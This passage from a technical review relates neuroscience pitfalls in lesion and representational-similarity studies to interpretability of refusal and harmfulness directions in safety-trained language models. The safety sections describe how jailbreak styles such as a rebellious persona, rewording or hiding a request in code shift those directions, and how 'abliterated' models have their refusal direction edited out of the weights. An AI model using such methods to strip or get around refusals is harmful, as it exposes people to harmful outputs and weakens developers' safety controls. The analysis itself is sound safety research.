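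The alignment index can change even when a network's behaviour doesn't. In a further test, Kao and colleagues applied an invertible linear transformation to the trained networks' states and adjusted the connections and readout to compensate. As long as the networks behave approximately linearly, the altered versions produce the same movements from corresponding starting states, but their alignment index was higher. This is the problem of choosing an inner product again, because the angle between two patterns depends partly on the coordinates used for the network's states.

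The transformation helps explain why the original networks had orthogonal phases. In those networks, activity grows briefly when movement begins. A stable network can't keep amplifying activity in the same direction, so the growing activity has to rotate away from where it started. The transformation removed the growth and much of the rotation with it.

*Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the low index with a different network. In the recordings, neurons' preferred reach directions during preparation and execution had a correlation of 0.4. This was low enough for the leading subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, but the remaining overlap let activity pass from one pattern to the other with little outside input. Treating that overlap as zero would miss part of the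 mechanism.

### Preparation and movement across the brain

A similar transition occurs well beyond motor cortex. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained mice to watch a moving striped pattern and lick a spout when it sped up. They recorded 15,406 units, mostly single neurons, across 51 brain regions.

In each region, they looked for "movement dimensions", along which activity best matched that of the brainstem areas that drive licking. They then defined "movement-null dimensions" at right angles to these, so the orthogonality was built into the method. They found that activity before a lick lay mainly in the movement-null dimensions in every region where the method fitted well. Shortly after the lick began, activity switched to the movement dimensions almost simultaneously across the brain.

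Khilkevich and colleagues also found that evidence about the pattern's speed built up along the main movement-null dimension, which also carried preparation for the lick. This could explain how the evidence reaches so many regions without making the mouse lick too early. Training seems to create much of this arrangement. In mice that had seen the same patterns but received rewards at random, frontal motor cortex and several other regions lacked prominent responses to changes in speed.

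Although these recordings don't show what erasing the movement-null activity would do, they show why orthogonality is weak evidence of independence. A language model could likewise represent "this request is harmful" in a direction orthogonal to the one that triggers refusal, and a later layer could copy the information from the first direction to the second.

### Strong signals in areas that a task can do without

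Neuroscientists silence a brain area to find out whether it matters for a task. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, did this across the upper surface of the mouse cortex. The mice saw a striped image on each side and turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast one to the centre. If no image appeared, they had to hold the wheel still.

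Just before a mouse moved, activity in almost every imaged region predicted the movement. The signal was strongest in the primary motor and somatosensory areas, which deal with movement and touch. In recordings of individual neurons, 15% of neurons in primary motor cortex and 20% in primary somatosensory cortex carried this signal. Signals about the images were much more localised, appearing mainly in visual cortex and the secondary motor area at the front of the brain.

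Zatka-Haas and colleagues then used a laser to silence one of 52 sites at a time. When both images had the same contrast, silencing visual cortex on one side of the brain reduced choices towards the opposite side by 35%. Silencing the secondary motor area reduced them by 22%. Silencing other areas didn't bias the choices. Silencing the primary motor and somatosensory areas didn't change how often the mice moved, even with nearly three times the laser power. Silencing primary motor cortex did have a small effect on the movement itself, reducing the wheel's peak speed by 21%.

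In the study, the more accurately the image on the opposite side could be decoded from an area's activity, the more silencing that area biased the mouse's choices. A model fitted only to recordings also predicted the types of error that silencing would cause. However, the strength of the movement signal in an area did not predict how silencing that area affected whether the mouse moved. A probe's accuracy can therefore be a good guide to causal importance for one variable but not for another in the same network.

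Zatka-Haas and colleagues caution that other areas may have compensated, or that the movement signal may be spread so widely that silencing one site barely disturbs it. Their results show that the mice could decide to move when any one of these areas was silenced, but don't show that they could do so without the signal.

### Why silencing an area can have no effect

A brain area can also influence a decision substantially and still seem unimportant when silenced. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) analysed an example in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*. Monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in area VIP predicted their choices better than neurons in area MSTd, but silencing VIP didn't make the judgements less precise, while silencing MSTd did.

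Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues treat the monkey's judgement as a weighted average of an estimate from each area. If the weights are a for MSTd and b for VIP, with a + b = 1, the variance of the judgement is

a²M + b²V + 2abS

where M and V are the variances of the two estimates and S is their covariance, which measures the noise they share. A lower variance means a more precise judgement. Silencing VIP sets b to 0 and a to 1, which leaves a variance of M.

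They fitted two models that make different assumptions about the noise. Putting their estimates into the formula gives:

| | Little shared noise | Substantial shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on VIP | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Variance with both areas active | 16.9 | 5.8 |
| Variance with VIP silenced | 15 | 5 |
| Variance with MSTd silenced | 45 | 38 |

In both models, silencing VIP has little effect and silencing MSTd greatly impairs the judgement. But VIP contributes more than half of the judgement in one model and almost nothing in the other.

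When there is little shared noise, VIP has too much weight for such a noisy area. The best weight, 0.25, would give a variance of 11.25. Silencing VIP moves the weight from well above this optimum to well below it, and both errors raise the variance by about the same amount. When there is substantial shared noise, the monkey largely ignores VIP, but VIP neurons still predict its choice because they share noise with MSTd, which the monkey uses.

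Partial silencing could distinguish the two explanations. If the brain gives VIP too much weight, silencing it slightly should improve the monkey's judgements, and silencing it further should make them worse. Both models assume that the brain combines the areas linearly and that silencing one doesn't change activity in the other, although Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that their conclusions can still hold when there are some connections between the areas.

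### Compensation and redundancy

Sometimes silencing neurons has a clear effect that then disappears. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, an area known to be important for judging motion. Two monkeys judged whether a field of moving dots drifted left or right. The neurons in each cluster responded most strongly to the same direction, so suppressing them should have biased the monkeys' judgements against that direction.

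The light biased choices, but only early in each session. Fetsch and colleagues measured the bias by how much the proportion of dots moving together would have to change to produce the same shift in choices. It was 3.5 percentage points over the first 500 trials and 0.7 points after that, not significantly different from zero. The bias faded even though the light still suppressed firing, by an average of 28% in the early trials and 40% in the later ones.

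The bias also depended on how long the dots were visible. Among the early trials, it was 4.7 points when they appeared for less than about 350 milliseconds and 0.6 points when they appeared for longer. The monkeys couldn't know in advance how long a trial would last, so something must have changed within a fraction of a second. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later stages of processing detected the abnormal signal and relied on other neurons instead. The monkeys were rewarded slightly more often on trials with the light, so they probably weren't learning to correct errors that lost them rewards.

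An experimenter who tested only long trials or late sessions would have wrongly concluded that MT plays no part in judging motion. Researchers may have made a similar mistake with LIP, another area whose activity reflects decisions. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites work in which silencing LIP did not affect how accurately monkeys judged motion. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) later reported that silencing LIP does cause deficits, but that monkeys compensate for them on two time scales.

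Redundancy can also hide an area's role. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanently destroying either one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Someone who destroyed them one at a time and waited for the animal to recover might conclude that neither was needed for eye movements.

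Recovery of a behaviour doesn't always mean that the original mechanism has been restored. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that songbirds use for singing. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned to something very close to the original, even though some of the activity in the circuit remained abnormal.

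### Off-target effects

Silencing can also make an area seem more important than it is. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022) describes a trade-off between silencing all of an area and leaving its neighbours unaffected. If the silencing spreads, the deficit may come partly from silencing the neighbours. If part of the area stays active, that part may be enough to perform the task, and the area seems less important than it is.

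Silencing one brain area can also affect others by depriving them of their usual input. Zatka-Haas and colleagues considered whether silencing the secondary motor area harmed choices only by disturbing visual cortex. They used brief laser pulses to find out when each area mattered. Pulses to visual cortex stopped affecting choices about 130 milliseconds after the images appeared, while pulses to the secondary motor area continued to affect them until about 174 milliseconds. This later effect is hard to attribute to visual cortex.

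### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to a component stops a model refusing harmful requests but doesn't affect its ability to do mathematics. This result, called a single dissociation, doesn't show that the component is specific to refusal. Both tasks might use the same resource, with refusal requiring 80 units and mathematics 50. Damage that reduced the supply from 100 units to 60 would then stop refusal and spare mathematics.

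This explanation is ruled out by a double dissociation, in which damage to component A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to component B impairs task 2 but not task 1. In the example, no reduction in the shared supply could stop mathematics and leave refusal intact. A double dissociation therefore shows that the tasks differ in which components they need, not just in how much of a shared resource they need, but it doesn't show that A exists for task 1 or B for task 2.

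Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this limit on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early video game console, disabled the transistors one at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting.

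Some transistors were necessary for only one game. If disabling one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another does the reverse, this is a double dissociation. But neither transistor is specialised for a game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and the games happen to use different combinations of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the processor could have repeated one operation, such as the same sum, instead of running a whole game.

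Double dissociation has another limitation when one ability depends on the other, as refusal depends on comprehension. A model that cannot understand requests might still refuse all of them, but it cannot selectively refuse the harmful ones. No damage can therefore destroy comprehension and spare selective refusal, however cleanly the model separates the two functions, so failing to find such a case is not evidence that they are entangled.

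A double dissociation is still possible between refusal and abilities that refusal doesn't need, such as long division. To demonstrate it, someone would have to remove refusal and show that the model can still do long division, then remove long division and show that the model still refuses selectively. Ablating a refusal direction tests only the first of these.

### Different mechanisms with similar representations

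Neuroscientists often compare a brain with a model using representational similarity analysis (RSA). As *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) explains, RSA builds a table for each system showing how similarly that system represents every pair of stimuli, then measures how well the two tables agree. CKA does much the same with centred Gram matrices, so the two methods share several weaknesses.

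Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, use a small network to show that equally good codes can produce different similarity tables. The network uses four neurons to represent a direction on a circle, and their preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the test stimuli are the same four directions, each one activates a different single neuron, so the similarity between any two different stimuli is 0.

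Rotating all the preferred directions by 45 degrees makes each test stimulus activate two neurons at a strength of 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli then share one active neuron, so their similarity rises to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either version, but the similarity tables differ, and the CKA between the two networks on these stimuli is only 0.82.

The reverse error is just as easy to construct with another four-neuron network, in which each neuron responds to exactly one of the original test stimuli and to nothing else. Its table is identical to that of the unrotated network, so RSA and CKA both give a perfect score. But the networks respond differently to a stimulus at 45 degrees, which activates two neurons in the unrotated network and none in the new one. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also note that the choice of test stimuli can mask or exaggerate differences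 between codes. Similarly, two language models could match on a fixed list of harmful prompts and differ on rephrased ones.

Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in models fitted to real recordings. In one version of their motor cortex model, outside inputs specified the direction of the reach throughout. In another, connections within the network generated most of the directional activity during movement. The two versions produced almost indistinguishable activity. During movement, their average canonical correlations with the recordings were 0.74 and 0.82, so the second fitted only slightly better. The researchers chose between the versions mainly by assuming that the brain avoids large outside inputs because they use energy.

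Functional MRI adds a further problem because its signal peaks about six seconds after the neurons are active, so responses to events close together in time overlap. Apparent similarities may then reflect the design of the task. *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019) offers a statistical method to reduce this bias. Language models have no such delay, but the shared prompt templates mentioned earlier pose a similar risk. Cloos and colleagues' optimised data showed that a high score doesn't guarantee that task information is present at all.

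### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of these difficulties come from working with living tissue. Elsayed and colleagues recorded about a hundred neurons out of many millions, whereas a researcher can record every activation in a layer of a language model. An edit to the model doesn't accidentally spread to neighbouring units. The researcher can also undo the edit exactly and rerun the same prompt, so that the edit is the only difference between the two runs.

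A model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate for an ablation over hundreds of prompts, as Fetsch and colleagues' monkeys seemed to do for inactivation over hundreds of trials. It could if someone trained it further, which would be closer to the songbirds' recovery. Fast compensation is still possible, because later layers can make up for an earlier loss while the model processes a single prompt.

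Redundancy also occurs in artificial networks, where it is easier to test. A researcher can ablate two candidate directions separately and then together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each direction was probably compensating for the loss of the other. Researchers can just as easily weaken a direction in small steps to see whether performance first improves and then declines, as Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues predict for a brain area with too much weight.

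In a model, off-target effects arise because removing a direction from the residual stream changes the input to every later component that reads it. Some of those components may receive activations unlike any they encountered in training, and a loss of capability could result from that disruption instead of a real dependence on the direction. Removing random directions of similar variance would help show how much damage the disruption causes by itself.

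A transformer layer can read from one direction of the residual stream and write to an orthogonal one, just as the motor cortex model copies p into m. To test for such a link, a researcher can change the activation along the earlier direction and measure whether activation along the later one changes. This test is still necessary when the cosine between the two directions is zero.

Jonas and Kording had all these advantages, including a complete wiring diagram and the ability to record and disable any transistor, but their methods still didn't reveal how the processor worked. Full access to a language model makes measurements more precise, but it doesn't show whether a component necessary for refusal is specific to refusal.

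## Angles and CKA scores measured in safety-trained models

Researchers have mostly applied cosine similarity and CKA to safety-trained models by recording and comparing activations, without changing the network. These comparisons are relevant to separability in the representational sense. Several of the published numbers have a different interpretation when compared with a suitable baseline.

### Harmfulness and refusal

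Models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones, so recognising harm and deciding to refuse may be separate signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that they are in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Their method, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *HARC*, reads activations at two positions in the prompt. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few template tokens that introduce its reply. The difference in means at the last instruction token gives the harmfulness direction, and the difference in means at the template tokens gives the refusal direction.

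Chua and colleagues computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine between them peaks near layer 12 and falls in the late layers (about 20 to 28), and the directions are nearly orthogonal by layer 27. The late layers therefore show little overlap, but this doesn't rule out a relation, because even a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance at this width.

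Both directions come from the same prompts, and only the token differs. A low cosine between them could mean that the model holds two concepts, or that it re-encodes one piece of information between the instruction and the template. To distinguish these possibilities, Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response were still aligned, and so were the two refusal directions. This supports the two-concept explanation, because position alone would not produce that pattern.

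The cosine between the two response directions is harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues defined harmfulness as the average for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones, and refusal as the average for refusals minus the average for harmful responses. The harmful average is therefore added in one direction and subtracted in the other, which pushes the cosine down. If the three averages were unrelated and equally long, the cosine would be −0.5, which is the shared-baseline artefact with its sign reversed, so a measured value near zero may hide a positive relation.

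Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, provide evidence that doesn't depend on the angle. Chua and colleagues measured how far successful jailbreaks moved the activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27. Prompts that gave the model a rebellious persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Prompts that reworded the request did the reverse, and prompts that hid the request in computer code scored low on both. The two scores can therefore vary separately. But the reworded prompts succeeded despite scoring high on refusal, so a high refusal score doesn't mean the model will refuse.

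*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that holds harmfulness fixed. It sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. If harmfulness and refusal each added a fixed vector to the activation, subtracting the activations for answered harmful prompts from those for refused harmful prompts would leave the refusal vector, and so would the same subtraction for harmless prompts. The two estimates should then have a cosine close to their noise ceiling, which is roughly 0.8 based on the reported repeat samples, but the measured cosine was 0.28.

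Refusing a harmful request and mistakenly refusing a harmless one look related but quite different inside the model. Part of the difference may come from how the prompts were selected, since harmless requests that a model refuses are unusual and often sound harmful. The usual refusal direction, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for mistaken refusals. It seems to encode a good deal about whether a prompt is harmful, as well as whether the model refuses.

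### An angle of 82 degrees

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) covers 12 small models from four families. Each family has a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer estimated a harm direction for each model from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The average angle between this direction and the first principal component of the harmless activations, the axis along which they vary most, was 81.7 degrees, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal.

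The cosine of 81.7 degrees is about 0.14. The models have between 896 and 2,048 dimensions, so this is 4.3 to 6.5 standard deviations from the chance value of zero. It would be about nine in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Random directions in the same 12 models had an average angle of 88.1 degrees to the harm direction, or a cosine of 0.03. Directions can therefore be nearly orthogonal and still related, although the main axis accounts for only 2% of the harm direction's squared length. The angle also varied between models, and the largest, 87.3 degrees, is within about two standard deviations of chance.

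A baseline that allows for unequal variance, like the one Elsayed and colleagues used, reverses the conclusion. If the main axis of a model's activations carries 20% of the variance, a random direction drawn according to their covariance would typically have a cosine of around 0.4 with that axis. A cosine of 0.14 is low by comparison, so the harm direction seems to overlap with the main axis less than expected. The uniform baseline tests whether the two directions are related at all, while the covariance baseline tests whether they overlap less than an ordinary pattern of variation would.

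The relation is also of little practical use for detecting harm. Llorente-Saguer scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The difference-in-means direction averaged 0.975. The main axis averaged 0.665, hardly better than the 0.64 average for a random direction. The random average is above the 0.5 expected from guessing partly because the scoring flips the sign of any direction that does worse than guessing.

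### What remains after projecting a direction out

If a single direction carries the harm signal, subtracting each activation's component along it should make harm undetectable. Llorente-Saguer did this to recorded activations from the four instruction-tuned models, then fitted a new linear detector to what was left. The average AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.60, and for two of the models it fell almost to chance. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction.

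The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion because the method nearly guarantees a drop. Projecting out the difference in means makes the harmful and harmless averages identical along every remaining direction. Suppose ten orthogonal features each rise by 1 for harmful prompts. The difference in means is then a single vector that combines all ten, and removing it leaves no average difference in any of them. A linear detector then has almost no signal left to use, however many features carried it. Any remaining signal must come from differences in spread or from test prompts that differ from those used for fitting.

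The refitted scores also seem unstable. When Llorente-Saguer used activations from the last token of the chat template, the scores averaged 0.78 after projection. For Llama-3.2-1B, two appendices that describe the same procedure give 0.81 and 0.60.

A more informative test took the standard refusal direction, which is estimated from only the last token of the chat template, and projected it out of max-pooled activations. Llorente-Saguer had used max pooling in the main analysis to summarise each prompt by the largest value that each dimension reaches at any token. Harm remained almost perfectly detectable after the projection. In three of the models, the refitted AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.998 for both plain and chat-formatted prompts. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.93 to 0.95 for chat-formatted prompts.

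The max-pooled and last-token directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.30. This is roughly 9 to 13 standard deviations from chance, so the directions are clearly related even though removing one barely affects detection with the other. The comparison is limited because max pooling can combine values from different tokens into a vector that the model never computes, and projecting a direction out of that vector isn't the same as removing it from every token before pooling. Still, the result shows that "the harm direction" depends on how a researcher reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer draws the same conclusion and notes that a successful probe doesn't identify the feature the model uses.

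Training can move the direction too. Instruction tuning rotated it by 17 to 39 degrees in three model families, and the base model's direction still worked well on the tuned models. In Gemma-3, it rotated by 73 degrees. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the base direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, while the tuned model's own direction caught 75%. A company that kept using the base direction as its detector would miss most harmful prompts, even though the information needed to detect them was still in the model.

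### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety. A request may depend on a missing attachment, require a physical body, or be too vague to answer. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues estimated a direction in Gemma 2 9B using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

The lowest cosine, −0.06, is between refusals of incomplete requests and refusals in XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution. The highest, 0.92, is between refusals of hate speech and refusals to assist with crime. The directions form two clusters. The seven safety-related kinds of refusal have an average cosine of 0.71 with one another, and the four kinds that concern missing information or abilities average 0.64. The average between the clusters is 0.42.

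Estimation noise can't explain these differences, because repeated samples of the same kind of refusal gave cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. These cosines are somewhat too high for the smallest categories, since any two samples of 32 from the 50 hate-speech prompts share at least 14 prompts, but correcting for this overlap would hardly change the conclusion. The topics of the prompts are not an obvious explanation either, because each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds.

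A bigger concern is that 10 of the 11 directions are calculated by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts from WildGuard. Unrelated categories could therefore have cosines of about 0.5, which is close to many of the published values. Only XSTest supplies its own harmless prompts. The table gives each safety dataset's average cosine with the four directions in the other cluster, calculated from the full matrix that Joad and colleagues published.

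| Source of the safety prompts | Uses the shared harmless pool | Harmful and harmless prompts from one dataset | Average cosine with the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | Yes | No | 0.64 |
| SorryBench | Yes | No | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| XSTest | No | Yes | 0.12 |

We would expect this pattern if the choice of datasets raised the cosines. The four non-safety directions come from comparing CoCoNot prompts with WildGuard prompts, so they include any difference in style between the two datasets. The CoCoNot safety direction includes the same difference, and the SorryBench directions include a similar one. WildGuard's direction shares the pool of harmless prompts but not the change of dataset, and its average cosine is half SorryBench's. XSTest's direction shares neither and has the lowest average.

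The overlap may still be real, because the datasets contain different safety prompts and some may be closer to the non-safety refusals. If the artefact is large, the clusters are further apart than the matrix indicates. Giving each kind of refusal its own matched harmless prompts would test this.

Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to look for features common to 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 features whose firing rate rose most from answered harmless prompts to refused ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, whereas random lists would share essentially none. This overlap may exaggerate how much the kinds of refusal have in common, because a sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one token. Many of the 1,000 may never have fired on these prompts, and features tied at zero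 change could fill every list in the same order.

### Refusals with matched controls

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a matched comparison, which the 11 directions lack. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares knowledge refusals, where the model can't know the answer, with safety refusals, where the answer could do harm. The dataset has 213 sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. In one set, a request for a fictional character's phone number draws the knowledge refusal, and a request for the Library of Congress's number is the control. A request for a neighbour's number draws the safety refusal, with a request for the building management office's number as the control.

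Son and colleagues subtracted each type's own controls and compared the resulting directions in three chat models and in versions of them with extra refusal training. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was 0.72 and 0.78 in two newer models, and 0.76 on a separate set of 125 matched examples. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures somewhat, but chance values in models of this width are around 0.02.

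The overlap is therefore unlikely to come from a shared harmless set. It is even higher than the 0.42 between Joad and colleagues' clusters, although the prompts, models and layers differ too much for an exact comparison. However, the instructions for writing the controls favoured public institutions and official contacts for both types, so both directions may partly represent the difference between a named individual and an institution. That would raise the cosine even without a shared refusal mechanism.

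Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, along the line halfway between the two, and a remainder specific to that type of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, which they describe as dominant. But this length can be calculated from the cosine c as √((1 + c)/2), so it isn't additional evidence. Two orthogonal directions would have a common part of length 0.71. The common part makes up 85% to 90% of the squared length, compared with 50% for orthogonal directions.

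Linear probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse, an asymmetry that cosine similarity can't measure because it is the same in both directions. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component.

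A difference in how far refusals shift the activations could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose both types of refusal move the activations in the same direction, by 10 for knowledge and 4 for safety, while all the controls stay at 0. The knowledge probe has a cut-off of 5 and misses every safety refusal, so its accuracy is 50%. The safety probe has a cut-off of 2 and detects every knowledge refusal. Comparing AUROCs would help to distinguish the explanations, since they don't depend on a cut-off.

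The two types also became easier to tell apart near the end of the network. When Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into words, the common direction promoted "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two types separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". They propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This order is less certain than the word associations because they measured the separation in raw units. Activations usually grow towards the last layers, which may account for some of the increase.

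### Drift during reasoning training

Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples can make a model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The smaller model fulfilled 10% of harmful requests before training and 20% after, while the larger model went from 13% to 25%. The effect didn't appear in an even larger Qwen model or in two models from other families.

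Zhu and colleagues used CKA to compare each layer before and after training to find where safety had changed. They computed the CKA distance separately for harmful and harmless prompts. This distance is larger when training has rearranged the prompts' representations more. The ratio of the harmful distance to the harmless distance should exceed 1 where training affected harmful prompts more.

| Model | Layers | Ratio of harmful to harmless drift |
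|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 20–26 | Peak of 2.27 at layer 23 |
| 7 billion parameters | 15–19 | 1.25 to 1.50 |
| 7 billion parameters | 21–27 | 0.70 to 0.91 |

Zhu and colleagues disregarded the ratios in the early layers because both distances there were close to zero. A ratio is meaningful only alongside the distances that produced it, since distances of 0.0003 and 0.0001 would give a ratio of 3 even though training had changed almost nothing.

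Even when the drift is sizeable, the ratio can differ from 1 although training changed both sets of prompts in the same way. Suppose the harmful prompts vary along one component with an eigenvalue of 2 and the harmless prompts along one with an eigenvalue of 3. If training adds the same unrelated component, with an eigenvalue of 1, to both sets, the CKA distance is 0.11 for the harmful prompts and 0.05 for the harmless ones, a ratio of about 2. Harmful prompts from a single benchmark may well vary less than a broad collection of everyday instructions. A useful control would be the ratio in models that kept their safety after the same training.

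The ratio can also miss the most relevant kind of change, because CKA ignores any shift that all the harmful prompts share. Zhu and colleagues measured such shifts separately, along a safety direction that distinguishes refusals from compliant answers. In the larger model, the activations moved away from refusal in every layer from 15 to 19. In the smaller model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero, although that model had also become less safe.

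Zhu and colleagues suggest the damage occurs because reasoning and safety directions point slightly in opposite ways. After rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, they found negative cosines in most layers, with an average size of 0.13. This is about six to eight standard deviations from chance, so the two directions seem related. But they derived the reasoning direction by comparing correct reference solutions with the model's own wrong answers, so it may partly reflect the difference between other people's writing and the model's. The agreement between layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

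### Readable signals that the model may not use

Zhu and colleagues also trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to predict whether the model would refuse. After the reasoning training, the harm probe was still about 98% accurate in both models. The refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, at any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but no longer acted on it.

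The harm probe supports the first half of that conclusion only if it detects harm and not the style of a dataset. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts in one popular benchmark all end with a full stop, while the usual harmless prompts mostly don't, and that a classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. The high scores in that study are more convincing because Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

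The refusal probe may also have failed because it reads the prompt's activations, which come before the models decide whether to refuse. The reasoning examples taught the models to think at length before answering, so they may now make that decision while they write.

These observations are good evidence for separability in a limited, representational sense. A linear readout can detect harmful requests in many models, and readings of harmfulness and refusal can move independently. The evidence doesn't identify a unique harm direction, since the direction found depends on the token, the pooling and the comparison prompts. It also can't establish that the model uses what a probe reads. In the abliterated models, the refusal direction had been removed from the weights, yet the best harm detector's AUROC was within 0.007 of its value in the ordinary chat models, so the harm reading alone could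 not show which models still refused.

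## Overlap in the weights, and attempts to train around it

A probe that detects harm in a model's activations provides little evidence about how safety training changed the weights. Attempts to find a part of that change affecting only safety have mostly failed in models that have already been trained. However, several training methods have made models safer while preserving most of their other abilities.

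### Projecting later updates into an alignment subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues studied five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they split the alignment update (the aligned model's weights minus the base model's) into directions ranked by size, and used the span of the top k as the candidate safety subspace. Alignment teaches general helpfulness as well as safety, so they also built a narrower candidate by fine-tuning base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm.

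Next, they fine-tuned the models further on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If Δ is one of these later updates and the columns of U are the top k directions, the part of Δ inside the subspace is UUᵀΔ. They added only this part to the model and measured the effect. If the subspace is specific to safety, this part should produce much of the increase in harmfulness but little of the improvement in maths. As controls, they used k directions picked at random from the alignment update and k directions from a random matrix.

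The share of the harmful update's squared size inside the alignment subspace grew in proportion to k, as it did for the maths update and both controls, so the harmful update was not concentrated there. But the top directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. The table, calculated from the published scores, gives the effect of keeping a quarter of the directions as a share of the full effect of fine-tuning. The random directions in the table come from the alignment update. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, measures the maths gain, and a language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

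| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random directions | Rise in harm, top directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are those along which any update changes behaviour a lot, and that they amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally. The two smallest models fit this description fairly well. In the three largest, the top directions' advantage over random ones was bigger for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the top directions raised the harm score from 1.74 to 2.34, compared with 1.91 for random ones, while maths accuracy was 0.24 with the top directions and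 0.23 with random ones. This is only weak evidence of a safety-specific effect, because each accuracy, measured on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, has a standard error of about 0.012.

The narrower candidate was a weak test because the safety tuning had not worked very well. The tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. A subspace taken from that training may contain little about safety.

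The main result also held in a Llama 3.2 1B model that learned safety from pairs of better and worse answers, and no single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated safety from maths. In two Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one percentage point across all the projections, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness.

### Filtering harm out of a mixed update

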